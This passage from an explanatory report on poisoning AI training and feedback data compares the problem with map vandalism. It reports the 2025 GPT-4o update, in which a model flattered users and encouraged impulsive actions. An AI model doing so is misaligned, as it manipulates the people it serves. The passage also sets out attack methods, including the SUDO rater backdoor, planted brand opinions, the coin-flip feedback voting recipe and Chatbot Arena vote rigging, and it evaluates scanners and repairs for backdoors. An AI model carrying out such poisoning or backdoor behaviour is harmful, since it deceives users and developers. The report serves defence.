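where $C$ and $a$ depended on the size of the model and how long it had trained. The researchers proved that under standard smoothness assumptions $a$ should be 2, in which case a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. Their measured values were not whole numbers, and much of the paper tries to explain why. For a saboteur, though, the important point is that the damage shrinks with the share.

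A million poisoned pages would make up about 0.05% of Common Crawl's August 2026 archive before filtering. Halder and colleagues tested larger shares of poisoned data than the backdoor studies did, so their formula may not hold for shares that small. If it does, a campaign would need an enormous number of pages to make a model noticeably worse, and 250 documents would have no noticeable effect. Poison Fountain's supporters could do more harm with fewer pages if they all planted the same specific behaviour.

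### False pages found by live search

Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and base their answers on the pages they find. A false page can mislead a chatbot within hours, even if its model never trained on that page. This is similar to a fake listing on a live map, which stops misleading people soon after someone removes it. News reports often call it poisoning the model, although the model itself hasn't changed.

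In June 2026, AI answers on the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely said that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from his vice president, JD Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, traces this partly to r/poisonai, a group on the discussion site Reddit that invents stories for AI systems to repeat. One of the group's favourite stories was that Vance had died of rabies. The group started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

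Despite that headline, the error probably didn't damage any model. DuckDuckGo uses other companies' models, and at least two that Dellinger lists, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, came out in 2025, before the group existed. The AI seems to have combined several search results and confused the victim of the joke with his boss. Reddit is a good place to plant such stories because AI search tools cite it often.

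The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, has caused a more serious dispute. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Some commentators concluded that Russia was "grooming" language models by flooding their training data. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh et al., 2025) tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5% of answers and references to the network's sites in 8%.

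The two results are compatible. NewsGuard built its questions around false claims the network had already spread, which would raise the rate it found. Alyukov and co-authors argue that chatbots cite the network mainly on subjects that reliable sources have barely covered, so a search finds little else. Several chatbots in NewsGuard's test linked to the network's articles, which also suggests they were using live search. Neither study shows whether the network's text has changed any model through training.

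To separate the two causes, a tester can ask the same question with web search turned off. If the false claim disappears, it came from a page the chatbot had just read, and the operator can fix the problem by excluding that site. If it remains, the model probably learned it in training. This test works for a false belief that an ordinary question might reveal, but not for a backdoor, because the tester would have to guess the trigger. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned did as well on ordinary tests as clean agents, and almost never produced the malicious command without the trigger. So the lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody has planted a backdoor in a public model.

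## Which map defences would protect pretraining data?

A model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test, so an AI developer would do best to keep poisoned text out of the dataset. Mapmakers' defences might help, but each depends on a condition that may not hold for web pages.

### Holding periods and later corrections

A holding period works only if somebody finds the bad contribution in time and the developer then uses the correction. Mapbox published the false name for New York almost three weeks after volunteers had removed it, because nobody checked OpenStreetMap again. Downloading Wikipedia a day later than planned would not help either, since an attacker could make the edit a day later too. Carlini and colleagues propose a procedure for Wikipedia that avoids both problems:

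1. Copy each article at a set time, and keep later edits by ordinary users out of the copy.
2. Hold the copy for longer than volunteers usually take to find vandalism.
3. Apply the reverts and corrections that trusted moderators made during the wait, then publish the copy.

Only trusted moderators' changes can count in the third step, because an attacker could otherwise use it to delete honest text.

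In the edit history the researchers analysed, volunteers reverted 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. A one-day hold would therefore leave a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot as a five-minute hold. To get 250 corrupted articles into the snapshot, an attacker would need about 2,500 well-timed edits instead of 500, and volunteers would be more likely to notice the campaign. An attacker who chose articles that few people watch, or a language with few moderators, would need fewer edits. Carlini and colleagues also warn that moderators may miss edits that look valid to a person and affect only the model.

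The hold has to suit the detection lag. The fake listings that Google caught in the 2017 study lasted a median of 8.6 days, so an 8.6-day hold would have stopped only half of them. If Google removed them at a constant rate, the share that a hold of $T$ days would stop is

$$F(T) = 1 - 2^{-T/8.6}.$$

The last column of the table supposes that Google never found half of all the fakes.

| Holding period | Share stopped, of fakes eventually caught | Share stopped, of all fakes |
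|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8% | 4% |
| 8.6 days | 50% | 25% |
| 30 days | 91% | 46% |
| 90 days | 99.9% | 50% |

A one-day hold would miss 92% of the fakes that Google eventually caught, and no hold can stop a fake that nobody finds. Assuming a constant removal rate is probably optimistic too. About a third of bad Wikipedia edits last an hour, but only one in about 4,000 would if volunteers removed half of the remaining ones every five minutes. Edits that survive the first few minutes are evidently harder to find, and the same may be true of fake listings.

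AI developers can hold data for a long time before training on it. The *Olmo 3* team's copy of Wikipedia was more than two years old when the model came out, so the team could have applied two years of corrections without delaying the model. Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia about the attack and their proposals, and researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged the weakness, but the study does not report any change to the snapshots.

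Most of the web has no equivalent of Wikipedia's volunteers. A site's owner may delete a poisoned comment, but developers who have already copied the page will not know. They could collect the page again months later and drop any text that had disappeared. Graf and colleagues suggest a related check, which compares copies of a page from different crawls and treats newly added comments as riskier. These checks would work best on well-maintained sites. An abandoned blog may keep a poisoned comment for years, so attackers would presumably learn to prefer such blogs.

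### Unpredictable collection times

An attacker who wants to vandalise a Wikipedia article just before the snapshot has to know when the copying program will reach it. Wikipedia could make that time unpredictable by copying its articles in random order. The average bad edit lasts 2.5 hours, so if the copying took 24 hours, the edit would have only about a one-in-ten chance of being copied. By this reasoning, Carlini and colleagues estimate that random order would protect 89.5% of articles.

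Random order could cut an attacker's success rate by about two-thirds. Under the present system, an attacker who timed each edit to within an hour of the copying could succeed about a third of the time. Random order looks worse than the present system when compared with their estimate that only 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the snapshot, but that estimate is deliberately low because it counts an attempt as a failure whenever the timing is in doubt.

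The 89.5% figure also depends on the attacker giving up after the first revert. Someone with many Sybil accounts could keep restoring the edit. Random order would help small Wikipedias less because copying them takes less time. If copying one took an hour, the average bad edit would last longer than that, whatever order the pages were copied in. For the English Wikipedia, which already takes nearly a day to copy, switching to random order would take almost no extra work.

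Random timing would do little to protect the rest of the web, because an attacker who owns a domain or has left a comment on a neglected page can wait for the crawler.

### Contributor history

Map vandalism detectors such as Ovid rely heavily on each contributor's record. A web page has an address but often no identifiable author, so the site's reputation is the nearest substitute. Attackers can buy that reputation along with an expired domain, just as a fraudster who hijacks a restaurant's listing gets its good reviews. Criminals have already bought the lapsed domains of defunct banks to exploit their reputations.

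A respected newspaper's page may include comments from anyone, so a site's reputation doesn't show whether its comments can be trusted. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, and give less weight to pages where people can post without logging in. Few pages have comments, so removing them would lose only a little useful text, such as a reader's correction under a faulty recipe. It would block the route that Graf and colleagues studied, but attackers could still publish on their own sites.

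Wikipedia records who made each edit, so a developer could, for example, train on the latest version of each article that an established editor had left in place. This would treat many honest newcomers as suspects, but it would probably not drive them away as reverts do, because their edits would stay on Wikipedia and they would not know that a developer had skipped them.

### Corroboration by independent sources

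Overture can investigate a building that appears in only one of its sources. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly trust an image and its caption from the web only if the pair appeared on many sites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one.

Agreement between websites is weak evidence because so much of the web is copied. Two-thirds of the documents that passed the first filters for *Olmo 3* were exact copies of others. Comment attacks also spread poisoned text over many unrelated sites from the start. If a developer accepted a claim only when ten sites carried it, an attacker who would otherwise need 6,300 comments would need about 63,000. Graf and colleagues think automated tools could post between 100,000 and a million.

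Corroboration would also remove honest text that nobody has repeated, such as a local historian's account of a village school. It works best for facts that a developer can compare with a trusted reference. For example, one of the false beliefs that Zhang and colleagues planted was that California is larger than Texas, which a developer could check in any atlas. A developer could not use a reference in this way against a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger, because the gibberish contains no factual claim to check.

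### Re-checking content that has changed

Google now requires a new check when a business moves far from its verified address. Datasets that consist of links have a stricter equivalent, which Common Crawl doesn't need because it stores the pages themselves. The dataset's maker publishes a hash of each image, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. Anyone who downloads the image later recalculates the hash and discards the image if the hash has changed. Someone who buys an expired domain can still replace the image, but the replacement's hash will not match.

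Enforcing hashes would discard many harmless images, because websites often alter pictures for innocent reasons, such as to make them load faster. Carlini and colleagues tested this on Conceptual Captions 3M, using the original files from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the hashes would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the surviving images. Nearly all of these were probably harmless, since the researchers' search of the same dataset for hijacked domains had found only a speculator's advertisements.

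A perceptual hash allows more changes, because it stays the same when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture, but an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same hash as the original. Google makes a similar compromise when it lets a business move within its ZIP code without a new check. Google's compromise is safer, because a fake locksmith gains little by moving two streets away, whereas a small change to an image may be all an attacker needs.

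Hashes also cannot detect anything that was already wrong when the dataset's maker collected it. If an attacker owned the domain by then, the hash would match the poisoned image.

Carlini and colleagues contacted the makers of the datasets they had studied, who then added image hashes to six of them. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading such datasets, an option to check hashes. Three large datasets released after the first version of the study still had no hashes. Publishing hashes is also not enough if download scripts don't check them. Two older collections of face photographs had always offered hashes or had added them later, but most of the popular download scripts ignored them.

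### Human review

People can review map edits because the number is manageable and the truth is often visible. Mapbox's reviewers handled about 70,000 changes a day. The *Olmo 3* team had 9.7 billion documents left after removing copies. If 250 of those were poisoned and reviewers read 100,000 at random, they would have about a 1 in 390 chance of seeing even one poisoned document.

Reviewers might not recognise poisoned text. A mapper can visit a street to see whether it is one-way, but many texts have no ground truth to check against. Someone who reads a glowing opinion of Boeing cannot tell whether the writer meant it. The technical notes used to poison agents would also look ordinary. A reviewer could inspect the script recommended in them, but the attacker could keep it harmless until the model was in use.

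Review is more practical once a filter has picked out suspicious documents. The filters that developers already use were not built to do this, and they barely distinguish poisoned pages from ordinary ones. After text extraction, Dolma 3's filters kept 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the pages with ordinary comments, so they reduced the share of poisoned pages by only about a quarter.

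Purpose-built filters have also done poorly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests three on 5,140 mathematics examples, 100 of which were poisoned. Most versions of the filters found none of the poison. The best had an F1 of 0.378 and missed most of it, because the poisoned examples looked like normal questions and answers. Filtering pretraining data would be much harder, because perhaps only one document in tens of millions would be poisoned.

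Some filters compare the data with examples that people have already checked. According to *SAGE* (2026), several need between 100 and 1,000 of these trusted examples, and one uses 20% of the dataset by default. The accuracy of that filter falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the trusted share shrinks towards 0.5%. Even 0.5% of the *Olmo 3* documents would be 48 million documents to check. Other filters need no trusted examples, but they tend to discard large amounts of clean data. Nobody knows how much poison there is, so it is also hard to decide how much to discard. *TraceGuard* (2026) tries to solve this for captioned images by ranking the examples in several ways and using the agreement between the rankings to decide how many to remove.

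### What filters remove by mistake

Discarding a clean web page does much less harm than suspending an honest locksmith's listing. Suppose a filter caught 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. Among 9.7 billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 238 poisoned documents and 97 million clean ones. Only about one in 400,000 flagged documents would be poisoned, but the developer could delete them all and lose 1% of the data, far less than developers already discard to improve quality.

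The loss matters more if it falls on particular groups. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, an early dataset whose makers had removed every page containing a word on a blocklist. This removed an estimated 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of those in white American English. Nobody had intended to exclude these writers, and a poison filter that treated unusual language as suspicious could easily repeat the mistake.

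Developers have changed their filters since then, but they still discard most of what they collect. The 7.2% survival rate for pages with ordinary comments does not measure mistakes, because many pages are junk and the pipeline deliberately excludes other languages. To measure them, someone would have to judge a random sample of the rejected pages, as Google's reviewers do with Maps decisions.

### How much poison can remain?

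Each fake that a defence removes from a map prevents some harm. If Google removes 95% of the fake locksmiths, roughly 95% fewer people will call one. Poisoned documents, however, work together. Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough for a simple backdoor, while 100 were not. The filter in the example would stop an attack that used 250 documents, because only about 12 would remain. But if an attacker got 5,000 documents past the developer's other filters, 250 would remain after this one, and the backdoor would probably work as well as it would without the filter.

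Getting 5,000 documents that far would take about 126,000 comments, by the earlier estimate. This usefully increases the attacker's work, but Graf and colleagues think automated tools could still do it. The developer also can't easily tell whether 12 or 250 poisoned documents remain.

Map operators can tolerate a much larger share of bad entries than model developers can. Google Maps was still useful when almost 0.4% of its American listings were abusive. The same share of the *Olmo 3* documents would be 39 million, but 250 documents, or 0.0000026% of the total, might be enough to plant a backdoor.

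Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have the advantage of acting after attackers. Once a developer has copied a page, the attacker cannot change that copy to evade a filter invented later. This helps only if the developer applies the new filter before training. Attackers can also test their pages against any filters that developers publish.

### Finding a backdoor after training

An OpenStreetMap moderator undid the worldwide attack of May 2024 in 12 seconds, but nobody can revert a trained model like that. The surest repair is to train the model again without the poisoned documents. If the developer saved copies of the model during training, they may be able to resume from one of those instead. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly through the data, the model would have seen 100 of them after 40% of the training. That was too few to create the backdoor in the experiments,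 so the developer could resume from a copy saved at that point, but would have to repeat the other 60%.

First, somebody has to discover the problem. Google depended heavily on users to report the fake listings that its software missed, but nobody complains about a backdoor until the attacker uses it. A planted preference affects everyone who asks the relevant question, but a user who hears that HP's printers are better than Epson's has little reason to complain.

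Developers therefore need to search the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that requires no knowledge of the trigger or of the planted behaviour. It exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 pieces of text that the model produces in response. These often include poisoned training examples.
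2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this text, since the trigger is likely to be among them.
3. It adds each candidate to ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the model pay little attention to the rest of the prompt and give less varied answers, which also differ from its usual ones.
4. If one of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

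The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed insult in response to a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code in response to one. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 20%. The scanner doesn't need to find the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the behaviour.

All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning and had fixed strings as triggers, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's basic idea on a model whose trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

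Another method searches the model's parameters for the trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this method correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker trained the model to evade the method, it found none of the triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Someone who publishes a finished model could train it this way, but an outsider who only posts comments could not.

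According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the company offers malware scanning for prominent models in Foundry, its AI development service, to detect malicious code in their files. The company describes backdoors as subtler, because the model has learned the harmful behaviour and there is no malicious program to find.

### Removing a backdoor

Further training on clean data is the simplest treatment, but it is unreliable. In Souly and colleagues' German experiment, it weakened the backdoor at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data, with no clear pattern. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) fine-tuned two backdoored 4-billion-parameter models on clean examples. On average over six backdoors, the trigger still worked 69% of the time in one model and 65% in the other, down from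 about 99%. The results varied widely between backdoors.

Their own method, NEEDLE, edits the parameters directly. It compares the model's internal activity with and without the trigger and summarises the difference as a direction $b$, a list of numbers scaled to length 1. Let $W$ be a parameter matrix that contributes to this activity. Replacing $W$ with $W - b(b^\top W)$ would remove the matrix's contribution along $b$. But in one test, this simple edit also made the model give harmful answers 14 percentage points more often, because $b$ overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests.

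NEEDLE therefore makes the change along $u$, the part of $b$ that lies outside those refusal directions:

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

Since $b^\top u = \lVert u\rVert^2$, the new matrix contributes nothing along $b$. Its contribution along the refusal directions stays the same because $u$ is at right angles to them. A further adjustment corrects for edits to earlier layers. In the test where the simple edit had raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 points, NEEDLE raised it by about 6.

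On average, NEEDLE reduced the trigger's success rate to 1.7% in one model and 5.0% in the other, and general ability fell by less than 1%. It eliminated a backdoor that inserted a secret key into code. It did worst on a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, because it could not easily separate those refusals from the ones it was meant to preserve.

The developer has to know the trigger before using NEEDLE. The Microsoft scanner might find it, but any trigger the scanner missed would stay in the model. *BackFlush* (2026) presents a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. One version cut the success rates of several kinds of trigger from 95–99% to 1–4%, but it made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text.

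These repairs are promising for fixed triggers in fairly small models. But Kim and colleagues, like the Microsoft team, planted their backdoors by fine-tuning. Nobody has yet shown that the same methods would find and remove a backdoor that a leading model learned from a few hundred web pages during pretraining.

### Which defences to adopt

| Defence | Why it works on maps | Does web text meet the condition? | Main cost | Verdict |
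|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding period | Somebody finds bad edits during the wait | Mostly on Wikipedia, rarely elsewhere | Older data, which developers already accept | Adopt for Wikipedia; weak elsewhere |
| Applying later corrections | The source publishes its repairs | Yes on Wikipedia; other sites may delete text without notice | Collecting pages again | Adopt, since a hold is useless without it |
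| Unpredictable collection times | Volunteers remove most bad edits quickly | Only on well-patrolled sites | Almost none for the English Wikipedia | Adopt for large Wikipedias |
| Contributor history | Every edit belongs to an account with a record | Yes on Wikipedia; elsewhere attackers can buy or borrow a site's reputation | Some honest comments | Filter comments separately; do not rely on a domain's past |
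| Corroboration | Independent sources describe the same place | Seldom, because sites copy one another and many texts make no checkable claim | Rare but honest text | Use for checkable facts only |
| Re-checking after changes | The operator can distinguish important changes from trivial ones | Not for linked images; stored text does not need it | 62% of the surviving images in one test | Use hashes where the developer can afford the loss |
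| Human review | Reviewers can see or visit the truth, and the volume is manageable | No | Labour | Use for random samples and flagged documents |
| Rollback | The earlier version still exists and is quick to restore | Yes for a dataset, no for a trained model | Repeating some or all of the training | Save copies of the model during training, but do not count on a cheap repair |

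## How can human-feedback data be poisoned?

Poisoning pretraining data requires writing something for the model to learn from, but people who poison human-feedback data mostly judge answers that a model has already written and call the worse one better. Their opportunities depend on whose judgements the developer collects.

| Who judges | How they do it | What a dishonest judge controls |
|---|---|---|
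| Paid raters | Compare two answers to a prompt | The choice, and often the prompt |
| Volunteers | Compare anonymous models on a public site, or vote on replies in a forum | The vote, and the prompt or reply |
| Ordinary users | Click thumbs-up or thumbs-down while using a chatbot | The click and the prompt |

OpenAI trains on users' clicks, but publicly describes its other sources of training data only vaguely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its models first imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow OpenAI's rules, and that users like. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight each criterion has, or how many of the judgements now come from AI graders instead of people.

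Developers get data from volunteers too. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-known site where people compare anonymous models. According to its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, Arena gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models. It also publishes some of its data for anyone to use.

When training a model on mathematics, for example, a developer can often check answers with a fixed rule and reward the model when they pass. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that such training uses no outside preferences, so an attacker has none to corrupt. The paper mentions an exception, in which other researchers poisoned a system that let untrusted computers supply the answers. But no fixed rule can decide which of two condolence letters is kinder, so developers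 still need people or AI graders to judge them. If an AI grader learned from human feedback, poisoned feedback could corrupt the grader first.

### A rater with a secret word

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a dishonest rater who writes harmful requests, adds the secret word SUDO to each one, and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. If the attack works, the finished chatbot refuses harmful requests as usual but complies with any that contain the word.

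They simulated this rater with about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, adding the word to some prompts and swapping their preferred and rejected answers. They then trained reward models and chatbots with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the total, cut its accuracy on prompts containing the word from 75% to 44%, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed even when 10% of the data was poisoned, so a developer's usual tests would not reveal the problem.

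The chatbot was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were poisoned. A rater who did 50 comparisons a day would need about two months to supply that many.

Rando and Tramèr attribute the difference to the rater's limited control over the last stage of training. In that stage, the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the rater can neither choose nor label the answers. The chatbot also has to write a harmful answer before the reward model can reward it. More poisoned data makes the reward model more confident in its mistakes and puts the secret word in more of the prompts the chatbot is trained on.

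Poisoning 3% of the data was enough to create a backdoor if the last training stage went through the data twice, or if the rater concentrated on murder. The backdoor that concentrated on murder worked less well on other kinds of harmful requests.

These figures assume that the developer reuses the raters' prompts in the last stage and doesn't check the ratings. With different prompts, the chatbot might never encounter the secret word in that stage, and the attack would probably need more poison or fail.

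### Planted opinions

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a chatbot praise or criticise six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, without a secret word. Their attacker can add examples to a public preference dataset, which many developers download, without working as a rater. The team used two datasets, one built from Reddit votes and one from another part of Anthropic's collection.

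A Google language model rewrote good answers to mention the target favourably or unfavourably. The researchers added pairs that ranked these answers above ordinary rejected answers, and above answers that expressed the opposite opinion. The poisoned pairs made up 1% of the Reddit dataset and just under 5% of the other dataset.

On average, the poisoned reward models scored a planted answer higher than the answer people had originally preferred in 80% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the opinion. Poisoning accounts for only part of the Reddit result, because a clean reward model already scored the planted answers higher 65% of the time, perhaps because the language model wrote more polished replies than Reddit users do. On Anthropic's data, poisoning raised the rate from 22% to 88%.

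The team had the chatbot write 32 answers to each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best, and trained the chatbot on those picks. They did this three times. They counted an attack as successful if the planted opinion became more common and ended up in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers.

By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the 12 attempts to plant a favourable opinion, the opinion appeared in at least 95% of the top-ranked answers. That rate is too high for most purposes, because a chatbot that praises Coca-Cola whatever the question would soon attract attention. Unfavourable opinions were harder to plant, and in five of those attempts the opinion appeared in 3% or less of the top-ranked answers.

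This experiment also helps explain why a corrupted reward model may fail to corrupt the chatbot. The reward model can only choose among answers that the chatbot writes. If each answer has a probability $p$ of containing the planted opinion, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 32 contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

This is about 3% if one answer in 1,000 contains the opinion, 28% if one in 100 does, and 81% if one in 20 does. In the experiment, every attack succeeded when the chatbot expressed the planted opinion in more than 5.3% of its answers before the reward model was used. The team had made such answers more common by also poisoning the chatbot's earlier training.

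*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies a more limited attacker, who can reverse choices in an existing dataset but can't add new comparisons. This attacker couldn't add praise for Coca-Cola to a dataset that never mentions it.

### One user's votes

Ordinary users can't write the chatbot's answers either, but they can ask it to repeat something. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, use this to plant a belief in an imaginary animal called a wag:

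1. The user asks the chatbot to flip a coin, and to reply that the wag is an African animal if it lands heads, or that no such species exists if it lands tails.
2. The user clicks thumbs-up when the chatbot gives the false reply and thumbs-down when it gives the true one.
3. The user repeats this many times, sometimes adding the question "What is a Wag?" to the request.
4. The developer later trains the chatbot on everyone's clicks, including these.

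The coin matters because training has little effect if the chatbot always gives the desired answer, and the user has nothing to reward if it never does. GPT-5 gave the false reply 43% of the time, so the request works on a strong commercial model. But the researchers simulated the votes and the training, using only open models with 7 billion parameters.

In the main experiments, 200 of 2,000 training examples were poisoned. The table shows how often the model then chose or wrote what the attacker wanted.

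| What the attacker planted | Choosing between two answers | Writing its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| The wag | 51%, or 65% with the question added (5% before) | Almost never |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | Almost never |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Random guessing between two answers would pick the false one half the time, so the 51% result for the wag shows that the model had stopped reliably rejecting the claim, not that it had come to favor it. When the model wrote its own answers, it reverted to what it had learned in pretraining, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run where half of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time.

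The code result is more worrying. The insecure programs turned off a check that a website is genuine, which would let an eavesdropper intercept the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the insecure code was easier to plant because the model could already write it, so the votes only had to make that version more likely rather than teach the model a new fact.

These results come from a training method that learns directly from approvals and disapprovals, without a reward model. The team also tried a method that learns from pairs of answers. Its effects look much weaker, at about 11% for choosing between answers about the wag and 5% for writing them, though the paper calls them comparable.

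### Does the share of false votes matter?

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues had found for pretraining. With only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The researchers think this is because ordinary votes are about other subjects and so don't contradict the false ones.

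Rando and Tramèr suggest the opposite, because training twice on data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than training once on data with 5%. But they never changed the size of the dataset, and training twice on the same 1,300 poisoned conversations differs from training once on 2,100 distinct ones. Their comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the share of poisoned conversations from the effect of their number.

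Whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the votes or a fixed number matters a great deal to a large chatbot service. If an attacker needed 5% of a million votes, casting those 50,000 false votes would take a large group of Sybil accounts. If a few hundred were always enough, one persistent user could supply them. Neither experiment comes close to a million votes, and the two used different training methods to plant different behaviours.

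### Rigging Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena asks volunteers to vote between answers from two models and reveals the models' names only after the vote. It uses these votes to score each model, with the same kind of formula that developers use to fit a reward model to people's choices. A high ranking is good publicity, so companies have a reason to cheat.

Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study done with the site's developers, trained simple programs to recognise a model from the words in its answers. When the attacker chose a suitable prompt, the programs were right more than 95% of the time for most models. Training the programs cost about $440.

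The researchers then added false votes to a simulation based on 1.7 million real ones. Moving a leading model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. Lifting Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127, but lifting the 129th-placed model by four places took only 381, partly because it had received far fewer real votes. The attacker also has to wait for the target to appear, so the simulated attacker had to request about 206,000 comparisons to cast those 3,127 votes for Claude.

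*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can raise a target model's score without having to wait for that model to appear in a comparison. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can affect the target's score. For example, if the target has often beaten Model B, votes for B make those victories count for more. In the paper's simulations, an attacker who used every comparison this way could improve a model's ranking with only hundreds of false votes.

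Both teams warned the site in the second half of 2024. It already blocked bots, limited how often people could vote and looked for suspicious voting patterns. It then began to add logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs. If each account could request only 100 comparisons, an attacker who needed 206,000 would need 2,060 accounts. That would be a nuisance, but the researchers who attacked Waze could have registered that many Waze accounts in just over two days.

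A company can also improve its ranking without any false votes. A study by Singh and co-authors, reported by The Decoder, found that Meta had privately tested at least 27 versions on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will look better than it should. Arena defended its integrity and disputed some of the study's claims. Meta acknowledged using a version of Llama 4 optimised for the site, and its ordinary version did much worse, which shows how far a developer can adapt a model to voters' tastes.

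### The GPT-4o update

Honest ratings can also make a model worse, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

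The update used users' clicks as a reward signal, but it also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. OpenAI initially thought that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the clicks had probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

For example, suppose a frank answer scores 3 points on the main signal and 1 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 2 and 3. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and clicks have 20%, the frank answer wins by 2.6 points to 2.2. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 2.4 to 2.2, even though users and the main signal still rate both answers the same way as before.

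Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. The trial could hardly have corrected a bias in users' clicks, because it relied partly on the same kind of clicks.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It has not published a comparison of the update with and without the clicks, so their exact effect is unknown. More clicks would not have solved the problem, because a preference that most users share doesn't average out. The May Day crowd in Berlin turned Google's map red in much the same way, without anyone intending to deceive Google.

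### Has anyone attacked a real chatbot this way?

No one has documented a case of someone deliberately poisoning a deployed model through feedback. Hillel and colleagues told major developers about their method but could not test it against the safeguards in commercial systems.

Chatbot Arena said in early 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have manipulated them with a script and made more than $10,000 by betting on the results. The site's operators said their defences work against such scripts, so the claim is disputed. Even if it is true, it does not show that any model learned from the false votes.

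A successful attack might easily go unnoticed, because a dishonest vote looks the same as an honest one. Even an obvious change can be hard to trace. The change in GPT-4o's behavior was obvious within days of the update, but a week after the release OpenAI still had only an early assessment of the cause. If a few hundred votes made a chatbot slightly more likely to write insecure code, its developer would probably attribute the bad code to the model's ordinary mistakes.

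## Which map defences would protect human-feedback data?

Google knows which account submitted each business listing. It can ask the owner for a video, limit what the account does, or delete everything it has added. A company that collects human feedback can likewise choose its raters, check their identities, limit how much each one contributes, and throw out a dishonest rater's judgements before training starts. Someone assembling a web crawl can do almost none of this, because the people who wrote the pages never signed up with them.

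### The price of an account

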